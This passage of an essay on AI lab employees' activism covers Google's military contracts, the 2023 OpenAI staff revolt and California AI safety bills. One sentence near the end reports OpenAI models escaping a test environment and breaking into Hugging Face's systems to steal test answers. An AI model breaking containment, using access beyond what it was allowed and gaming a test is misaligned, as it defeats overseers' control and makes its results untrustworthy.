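The two sides disagreed about what the contract was for. Google said it covered ordinary work for ministries such as finance, health and education, and was not aimed at classified or military work on weapons or intelligence. Biddle (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Nimbus supplies Israel's military and its leading weapons manufacturers with advanced AI tools. Google also had less room to concede than it had over Maven. Israeli officials said the terms barred the companies from cutting off service in response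 to a boycott campaign, so Google could not let the work lapse after a year or so.

On 16 April 2024, after years of petitions, protesters from a group called No Tech for Apartheid occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they sat in the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine of them that evening. Google began firing employees the next day, saying the protesters had disrupted colleagues' work and blocked access to its premises. The group replied that some of those fired had taken no part. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to all staff that the office was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

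A month later about 200 Google DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of the laboratory, sent its leaders a letter asking them to end military access to DeepMind's technology and create a body to prevent it in future. Time reported in August that the signers had received no meaningful response. The firings may well explain why the protesters stopped occupying offices, but the letter did not win anything either.

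### Google drops the pledge

On 4 February 2025, Google rewrote its AI Principles and deleted the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the post announcing the change. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* quotes him citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" as the reason, and reports that Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the decision.

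The new text committed Google to proceed where it judged that the likely benefits substantially outweighed the foreseeable risks. The 2018 version already applied a similar test to technologies that might cause overall harm. The new text dropped the 2018 bans on weapons and on surveillance outside international norms, which had applied however large the benefits might be. Hassabis later said that nothing about the principles had changed. Turner objects that a company that promises only to weigh each case has not committed itself to anything in advance.

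DeepMind's staff had another reason to feel let down. According to Hassabis, quoted in Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Google agreed when it bought the laboratory in 2014 that no DeepMind technology would be used for military or intelligence purposes. In 2018 Hassabis, DeepMind and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, also signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Employees could not legally enforce either promise.

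### The campaign against the classified agreement

By the end of 2025, Pentagon staff could use Google's Gemini model on a platform for unclassified work. In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which obliged military contractors to stop using them too. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed contracts on the Pentagon's terms.

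Turner had first tried to end Google's cloud contracts with US immigration agencies. Google had already ignored a large petition about this, and he guessed it would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned. He thought ten people who were hard to replace, or even one, might be enough, and he settled on Dean, then one of the leaders of the Gemini project.

In late February Turner posted a message in DeepMind's internal discussion channel urging the company to support Anthropic. More than 125 people reacted with a heart. He wrote to them privately, and within a day or two about 250 employees had signed a petition asking Dean to fight for restrictions on the military's use of Gemini. Several senior employees told Turner that if Dean took a stand with Pichai, they would too. This was an informal conditional pledge that depended on Dean acting first.

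Turner also wrote a 25-page alternative to an unrestricted contract so that Dean would have something specific to ask for. Under it, Google would refuse to supply AI for choosing targets without human control or for profiling people indiscriminately, but could still help with uses such as missile defense. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member review body, with two seats for the cloud division, that could delay a deal by up to ten days. Executives could overrule the body, but Google would have to report any overrides to all its AI staff each year. Executives could abolish the body only after giving notice and disclosing any unresolved breaches.

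Dean had lunch with Turner in March but did not take up Turner's proposal that he lead the body. Turner then sent the document directly to Hassabis, who passed it to two senior policy staff. Their junior colleagues liked it but told Turner that he would not hear back for months. Senior managers kept assuring Turner that Google would never accept "all lawful use".

On Monday 27 April, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a demand that he refuse all classified work. They included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to SpaceWar's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The signers reasoned that Google could not see how the military used its models on classified networks, so refusing was "the only way to guarantee" that the company would have no part in serious harm. The demand was simpler than Turner's framework and much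 harder to evade, but it left no compromise that the signers would have accepted.

Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), hours after news of the letter broke. The signers can hardly have influenced the decision in that time, although management had known since February that many researchers objected. Turner learned of the deal that night from a Signal group, and he writes that Google never announced it internally. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that a week later about 1,000 people had signed and some colleagues still did not know the letter existed.

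The staff did not obtain any enforceable limit in the contract, which allows "any lawful government purpose". The contract states that Google's AI "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and "should not be used for" them, but lawyers who spoke to Nolan said that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google cannot veto a use. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said the company must also remove technical safeguards that block anything lawful the government wants to do.

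Several people later resigned over the agreement. Turner left on 9 June. Three days later, Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported that René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, was leaving too. Sofia Liguori left in October, and other DeepMind staff turned to union organising. Dean left in the summer, but Turner notes that nothing public connects his departure with the contract.

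Turner also acknowledges that Google dropped a bid for a military drone contract after an ethics review, so the company apparently still turns down some work that is plainly about weapons. But under an agreement that allows all lawful uses, ethics reviewers have little to examine, because the Pentagon does not have to tell Google how it is using the technology.

### The case for defense work

Google's managers have defended military work on different grounds at different times. In 2018 they stressed how limited Maven was. Google co-founder Sergey Brin reportedly told a staff meeting that it was better for peace if armed forces worked with international companies like Google than only with nationalistic defense contractors. Robert Work, who had started Maven as deputy defense secretary, complained that the protesters considered the lives the software might take but not the soldiers and allies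 it might save.

By 2026 Google had stopped being defensive about its military work. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told employees in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the US military, according to Miller's *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (2026). A spokesperson said that Google was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" supporting national security, according to Tech Newsday's *Google signs Pentagon AI deal despite internal employee opposition* (2026). Hassabis argued that Google had to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. Nolan adds that refusing the Pentagon's wording could have exposed the company to serious legal and business risks, as had just happened to Anthropic.

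Employees who favour defense work have left a much smaller public record than those who oppose it, so most of the arguments for it come from executives. Employees who did not sign the 2026 letter cannot all be counted as supporters, because some had not heard of it and others may have been afraid to sign.

Turner replies to Hassabis that even someone who fully accepts the need to compete with authoritarian states can insist on conditions. Google could have offered the Pentagon the uses it considered acceptable and refused the rest. This answers the claim that democracies need AI well, but it does not address the fear of punishment, because Anthropic had offered the Pentagon restricted access and the Pentagon had cut it off.

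### Why 2018 and 2026 ended differently

| Factor | Maven, 2018 | Classified agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value | $9 million by Greene's account, with hopes of $250 million a year | Not public; a 2025 agreement had a ceiling of $200 million |
| Publicity before the decision | Nearly three months | Two months of wider debate, but only hours for the letter |
| Signatures | Nearly 4,000 | Over 600 that day, about 1,000 a week later |
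| Refusal to work | Engineers refused to build a security feature; about a dozen people resigned before the decision | No publicly known refusal before signing; several resignations afterwards |
| Competitors | Microsoft and Amazon also took part in Maven | OpenAI and xAI had signed; Anthropic had refused |
| Government | Let Google leave | Had punished Anthropic for refusing |
| Conditions for organisers | Open mailing lists, no mass firings of protesters | About 50 firings in 2024, fewer internal channels |

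The size of the contract does not explain much. Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work* reports that the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with the major labs were each worth up to $200 million. Alphabet's revenue that year was more than $400 billion, so even the full amount would have been about 0.05% of it. Giving up either contract would have made little difference to Google's revenue, though the company may have cared a great deal about the larger contracts that might follow.

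Rivals were also willing to do the work in 2018. The Maven petitioners knew that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part, and Google still backed down. In 2026, unlike in 2018, a rival had refused, and the government had punished it as a warning to others.

That threat probably influenced Google strongly, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the company had become less willing to concede long before it. Google kept Nimbus in 2021, when Washington was not threatening anyone over it and the company had not yet fired the protesters. It dropped the weapons pledge almost a year before the Pentagon's ultimatum. Greene's remark about a time when the company was actively seeking military work suggests that its managers were still unsure in 2018 whether they wanted it. By 2026 they had spent years pursuing it.

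OpenAI's experience also suggests that the threat did not force Google to accept such weak terms. OpenAI had reached its first agreement with the Pentagon two months earlier. That agreement led to staff dissent, a senior resignation and a customer boycott of ChatGPT, and Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Bullock thought OpenAI's terms offered some contractual protection against domestic surveillance that Google's lacked, although OpenAI had published only part of its contract. Customers may have influenced OpenAI more than employees did, and Google escaped most of the public anger because OpenAI had already drawn it.

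Refusing to work was also a better tactic in 2018 because Google had not yet built what the Pentagon wanted. The Group of Nine refused to work on an air gap, which physically separates a customer's computers from outside networks. By 2025 Google was selling a disconnected version of its cloud that could run Gemini and had government approval to hold secret data. Engineers who objected in 2026 could no longer delay the contract by declining a task. They would have had to threaten the development of Gemini itself, which only a few people could do.

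Whether such a threat would have worked is unknown. Turner infers that Dean never made one, because Turner would expect it to have won at least some binding provisions. This assumes that Dean had the influence Turner attributes to him. Pichai might also have judged that losing his chief scientist would do less harm than a fight with the government.

It is even harder to explain why fewer people signed. About 5% of Alphabet's staff signed the Maven letter, compared with roughly 0.5% of a workforce more than twice as large in 2026. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff, and that after the protest Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The firings of 2024 must have frightened some people as well. The Maven petition also circulated for about two months while Google still had a decision to make, whereas the 2026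 letter had been public for only hours when Google signed. With only two cases, there is no way to tell how much each of these differences mattered.

The Maven protest may have been part of the reason Google accepted terms with no enforceable limits. In March 2026 The New York Times reported, in a passage that Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract in 2018 when its employees protested, and they worried it might back out again. Turner counts their reluctance as a small success for his campaign, since it may have delayed the agreement. But it also gave Google a reason to prove that it was a dependable supplier, and accepting those terms would have been one way to do that.

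## The threat of mass resignation at OpenAI in November 2023

Most of the Google staff who opposed military work signed petitions, and relatively few resigned. At OpenAI, nearly the whole workforce threatened to leave in November 2023 after the directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on a Friday. The following Monday, most employees told the directors in writing that they would follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. He returned that week. No other group of frontier lab employees has won so much so quickly, so the episode is a good case for studying what makes a threat to resign effective.

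### What makes a threat to leave credible

A threat to resign is credible when the employer has good reason to expect that people will leave. Staff need other jobs they could take without ruinous loss. Enough people must join the threat, including some who are hard to replace, that the organisation could not carry on as before without them. The threat also needs a deadline, because managers with unlimited time can hire substitutes, raise pay or win people round one at a time.

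In the comparison set out earlier, a good destination for departing staff raises *q*, the decision-maker's estimate of the chance that they will leave. A larger number of people threatening to leave raises *L*, the loss if they do. A deadline rules out slower remedies that might have been less damaging than giving way. Because *q* is only an estimate, a threat can be credible even when many of the people making it would rather not carry it out.

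### From the dismissal to Altman's return

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring, he said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Several directors left in 2023, which changed the balance. The three independent directors then asked Sutskever for evidence. They were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

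Sutskever sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he expected that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

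On 17 November the four directors announced that they had removed Altman. In the statement published by OpenAI (2023), they wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered them in exercising their responsibilities. They gave no example and did not claim that he had endangered anyone. They appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They also removed Greg Brockman as the board's chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He quit the same day, and three senior researchers resigned as well.

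Over the weekend, Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without him, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever also testified that the board held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He said that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were more receptive, and that the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

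The Verge reported on Saturday that the directors had agreed in principle to resign, then wavered and missed a 5 p.m. deadline by which many staff were ready to leave. On Sunday, after more negotiations, they appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, to run the company. Dozens of employees announced they were resigning. Shear promised to investigate Altman's dismissal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there.

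The staff letter reached the board on Monday 20 November. In the text DailyAI printed, the signers wrote that the way the directors had removed Altman and Brockman had "jeopardized all of this work". They complained that the directors had produced no written evidence despite many requests for specific facts, and they criticized the board for Toner's remark about the mission. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* shows that they ended with three demands and a warning that they would leave "imminently". They added that Microsoft had assured them it had positions for everyone.

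The number of signatures rose all day. Early reports, such as Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*, gave more than 500 of roughly 770 employees, or about 65%. Vance, Ludlow and Savov's *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft* reported about 600, or 78%. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* then reported more than 700, or 91%. By Tuesday the total had reached at least 725, or 94%, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). The final figure was about 745, leaving some 25 employees who had not signed.

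Sutskever signed too, although he had just helped to dismiss Altman. The letter demanded his own resignation from the board (Fortune, 2023), and he posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, he said he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026).

The directors still did not give way on Monday. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying he would back Altman at either OpenAI or Microsoft. The two sides agreed terms late on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday.

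| What the staff demanded | What they got |
|---|---|
| All current directors resign | Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board; D'Angelo stayed |
| Two new lead independent directors, such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd | Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman; the economist Lawrence Summers joined; Hurd, a former congressman and OpenAI director, did not |
| Altman and Brockman return | Both got their jobs back, but neither regained a board seat at first |

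Altman also accepted an investigation into his conduct, which the staff had not asked for. On 30 November Taylor (2023) wrote that he intended to step away once the transition was complete. He was still chairman in February 2025, when the board rejected Musk's offer of $97 billion for control of OpenAI.

### How well the threat met the test

OpenAI's staff had somewhere to go, which is rare for employees threatening to resign together. Microsoft had publicly hired Sam Altman and, according to the staff, had offered jobs to all of them. It also supplied much of OpenAI's computing power, so in principle they could have resumed their research there. But few wanted to go. A former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to Business Insider reporting relayed by DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. People inside Microsoft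 saw a mass hiring as a last resort, and many at OpenAI were relieved when it did not happen. These accounts are anonymous and date from after the outcome was known, so they may make the threat sound more calculated than it was.

So many employees had signed that the directors could not safely ignore the threat, even if they doubted that individual signers were sincere. If only one signer in three had left, OpenAI would still have lost almost 250 people in a few days, probably including many senior researchers, since several had already gone.

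The threat's weakest element was its lack of a firm deadline. The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and would do so "imminently". Saturday's reported deadline had already passed without a mass departure, so the directors had some reason to think they could wait. However, Altman was due to start at Microsoft, and customers and investors were watching a company that had had three chief executives in three days. Each day of delay made it easier for staff to leave for good, which probably put pressure on the board as a deadline would.

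It is hard to separate the staff's influence from that of the investors. The directors had resisted pressure from investors and executives through Sunday night, when they chose Shear. They conceded within about two days of receiving the letter, so it probably mattered a lot. But Microsoft announced its plans for Altman on the same Monday as the letter, and its offer gave the staff a common destination. If the staff had not threatened to leave, Microsoft would have hired only a handful of people.

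The directors also had unusual reasons to give way. The independent directors held no equity, so a fall in OpenAI's value would not have made them poorer, but they risked losing the organisation they had a duty to steer. Toner's remark suggests that she did not think OpenAI had to be preserved in all circumstances, and a board that unanimously agreed with her could have refused however many people signed. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely 'No'". It is also unclear whether refusing would have slowed AI development, because staff who carried out their threat would have continued the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could overrule the chief executive.

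### Why almost everyone signed

Loyalty to Altman is the simplest explanation. Brockman and the three researchers resigned on the first day, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, and dozens more announced on Sunday night that they were leaving. Giving up a job, or showing readiness to, is better evidence of conviction than a signature, but these people were a small part of the workforce. Altman and Brockman also campaigned for support. McCauley, in video testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra, said she had heard that the two men were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

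Judging by their letter, many signers objected mainly to the board's secrecy. The directors had dismissed a popular and apparently successful chief executive and declined to explain why. Sutskever told lawyers for Musk's opponents that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", which may be why the board had no plan for persuading them. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, reports that the board distrusted Altman but could not convince executives and employees that he should go.

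Yet more evidence might not have changed the result. Sutskever had written the memo, and he testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Murati said at the trial that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Both signed the letter asking for Altman's return, though they probably knew the case against him best, so a signature cannot be taken as a sign of confidence in him.

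Their choice fits better with fear that the company would collapse. An employee who was content to work under Shear would still not want to stay at a company that had lost 600 of its 770 people. As the count rose, staying looked worse, and signing became the best way to avoid a collapse, even for someone who thought the board was right. In Granovetter's threshold model, described earlier, each new name gives the next person more reason to join. Here each new name also made a collapse more likely if the board refused.

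Money mattered as well. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was preparing to lead a purchase of shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and employees expected to sell some of their holdings. The Information reported that Altman's dismissal had put the sale at risk. One anonymous employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO", but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". The sale went ahead after he returned. One remark is not evidence of how many colleagues felt the same, and the financial motive is hard to separate from fear that the company would collapse, which would have destroyed both the research and the value of the shares. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing his equity that weekend, and his lawyer told him not to reveal what it was worth.

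Pressure from colleagues probably explains many of the last signatures. Wccftech, relaying the same Business Insider reporting, describes employees who felt pushed to sign. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who did not sign, also spoke of pressure. He agreed that the board should resign but objected that the letter did not require its replacement to be independent. The signers did, however, ask for two "lead independent directors". thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, points out that a large share of non-signers had left OpenAI within six months. They may have been frozen out, or they may have disliked the company's direction and wanted to leave anyway. Toner said in May 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

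This reverses the free-rider problem from Olson's account. A Google employee who signed against the Pentagon contract was opposing her managers, while at OpenAI most of the managers signed. If Altman came back, the employees who had not signed would be exposed. When the letter had 500 names, an employee who held out had 270 others with her, but at 745 names she had only about 25. This pressure grows as more people sign, so it can explain the rise from 90% to 97% much better than the first several hundred signatures. Those early signers must have had other reasons. The best supported are distrust of the board and fear for the company, with money reinforcing both.

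### Whether staff removed a check on the company

Some critics argue that the employees overrode the one body that could restrain OpenAI. McCauley testified that she had understood the nonprofit structure as built "to resist pressure from investors", and that the directors had come to doubt whether they could believe what Altman told them. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, for example, Altman told the board in late 2022 that the committee OpenAI ran with Microsoft to review the safety of new releases had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

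On this view, the staff's victory also had consequences. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury she worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. In 2024 the company dissolved her team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI, and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping such systems under human control. She left that year. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit board's central responsibilities include choosing, judging and, if necessary, dismissing the chief executive. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, and he based his criticisms of OpenAI on facts they asked him to assume.

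This reading assumes that OpenAI would have been safer under the old board, which depends on what would have happened if the board had refused the employees' demands. If most of the staff had left, the directors would have controlled very little. Critics must therefore suppose either that the threat was largely a bluff or that a smaller OpenAI would have been better for safety than an intact one. They must also blame the reversal for changes that might have happened anyway. Campbell herself described a gradual shift from research towards commercial products during her years there.

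Defenders of the staff reply that the directors never made a case about safety. They mentioned only candour in their announcement. Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's conclusions. The lawyers found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Altman then rejoined the board.

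The review gives the defenders weaker support than it seems to. Its client was a board created by the settlement with Altman. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had never released a written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. The people involved disagree about how the new directors learned the findings. Sutskever told lawyers that investigators had interviewed him, but that he was too far removed from the process to judge its integrity.

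Sutskever's own testimony is more damaging to the old board. He called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters". He had relied on Murati for much of his memo and had not spoken to the other executives whose experiences he described. One of his charges concerned a safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo, and he conceded that he had not really known whether Altman supported or opposed it. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". These admissions suggest that Altman's supporters could have attacked the memo effectively if the directors had published it on the Friday. They do not show that his allegations were false, and Murati's later testimony supports some of them.

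McCauley's account casts doubt on the defenders' assumption that a board's action protects safety only if it responds to a specific safety failure. Directors who meet a few times a year rely on the chief executive to tell them which models have passed review. If they cannot trust him on that, they cannot oversee safety, even if no dangerous product has yet appeared. The defenders must also treat staff consent as part of the board's authority. OpenAI's bylaws did not require that consent, and a majority of directors could remove a fellow director without notice. In practice, though, the board had little power to replace the chief executive if nobody would work for his successor.

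OpenAI's structure kept investors from removing the directors, but it did not protect the board from employees, who also held equity and could leave. When a board decision threatened the value of that equity, the staff had a financial reason to want what the investors wanted, and their ability to leave gave them leverage that the investors lacked. The evidence on motives is too mixed to say that they acted for the investors. Whatever their motives, a board in that position would need the support of at least some key researchers before dismissing a chief executive, and this board had apparently consulted almost none of them.

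On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, without deciding whether the directors had good grounds in 2023. The testimony also comes from people with a stake in the dispute, including Sutskever, who still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he gave his deposition.

The staff made no demands about safety. They could have demanded that OpenAI publish the reasons for the dismissal, keep directors with safety expertise or give the next board better access to information about its models. The new directors would have found it very hard to refuse 745 people who had just forced out their predecessors. But the signers had drafted the letter in a hurry to reverse one decision, and they had little reason to limit the power of a chief executive they were trying to bring back.

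## Appeals to lawmakers, from SB 1047 to the pacing statement

Unlike the OpenAI staff of November 2023, some lab employees have wanted new limits on their companies. They could try to persuade their managers or ask lawmakers to impose the limits on the company, and usually on its competitors too.

A company can more easily accept a law that also binds its competitors, because it won't fall behind them by slowing down. But staff have little leverage over politicians, who lose a few votes at most by refusing them. Staff can offer expert knowledge, and political cover for a politician who already wants to act. Both help most when the company's lobbyists are taking a different position. In 2024 lab employees backed a California bill that most of their employers opposed. In 2026 a much larger group signed a statement that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed.

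### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

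The bill would also have made developers civilly liable if their models caused disasters for lack of appropriate safeguards, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024). Outside auditors would have checked each developer every year. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the bill would have protected employees who reported potential dangers. It applied to any such developer doing business in California, so in practice it would have worked much like a national law.

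OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government. Google also objected, and Meta argued that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be held responsible for what other people did with them. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, joined seven other groups in a letter urging Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* reproduces the letter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, called the requirements premature in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) and said they would duplicate federal work.

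In July Anthropic asked Wiener to remove from the bill the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted some of its amendments, and in August Dario Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, said California should probably pass the bill.

### The letter to Newsom and the veto

The legislature passed the bill in August, and Newsom had until 30 September to decide. On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked him in a letter to sign it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill's sponsors later counted more than 120, in a statement quoted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. The signers, writing in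 a personal capacity, said that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain, and that companies could feasibly test for such dangers and take reasonable precautions.

Opponents of the bill had questioned its technical basis, so the letter gave Newsom useful evidence that some of the people who built the models thought the bill's central requirements were feasible. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reports that Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, objected that technology experts had not informed the bill. She and seven other California House Democrats wrote against it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, also opposed it.

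Fewer people defied an employer than signed, however. Some signers had already left their companies. Two of the bill's best-known supporters, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had resigned from OpenAI and, in August, published their own criticism of its lobbying. Anthropic staff who signed went only a little further than Amodei, and xAI staff agreed with Musk. Current employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta took the greatest risk.

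Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed that the risks deserved attention.

That reasoning did not contradict the employees, who had said that testing large models was feasible and had not claimed that small ones were safe. If small models are dangerous too, a wider law would be better than none. A supporter of the veto could reply that a badly aimed law would use up the political will for a better one. Newsom also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, used a similar figure in *Governor Newsom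 Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to argue that the veto was a setback for the whole world. Having so many AI companies in the state also gave a governor reason to avoid upsetting the industry, and the 113 employees had less influence than their employers.

### What came back in SB 53

Newsom then asked a group of academics to study how the state should regulate frontier models. They reported in June 2025. Wiener drew on their work for a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

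| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish an edited copy | Publish one and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
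| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law required much of what the leading labs were already doing voluntarily, such as the safety plans several had published, and left out most of what they had opposed. Anthropic endorsed it before the legislature's final vote. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed equivalent federal or European rules as compliant.

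A year later, the employees who signed the 2024 letter got a weaker version of the law they wanted. Their letter may have helped keep the subject under discussion, but the academics' report and Wiener's persistence influenced the law's text more directly.

### The summer before the pacing statement

By 2026 the labs were much more worried about the speed of AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the change to April, when Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. It warned in *When AI builds itself* that its models might eventually design their own successors, known as recursive self-improvement.

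The Trump administration had already begun to intervene. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the administration's approach over the preceding two months as a series of restrictions with few published rules. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Then on 21 July OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test.

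*Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week later, on 28 July. Its signers asked the US government to back an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signers he had talked to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

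The employees did not define "pace". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took it to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction may build AI above a specified level of capability. On that reading, a government would need ways to measure capability and check what companies are training, and the authority to stop them.

### Who signed, and how many

The launch-day list had 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous and nearly half came from Anthropic. The total passed 1,300 within a week. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave it as 1,324 on 2 August, and it later reached 1,386.

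Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's workforce had signed by the evening of 28 July, using employee counts from LinkedIn. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, quotes his figures. Gold (2026) asked all four companies on the day for their reactions, for *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

| Company | Signers at launch | Trask's count that evening | Employees on LinkedIn | Share | Response on the day |
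|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | Welcomed it |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | Agreed that pacing may be needed |
| Google and DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | No immediate reply |
| Meta | 62 | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Declined to comment |

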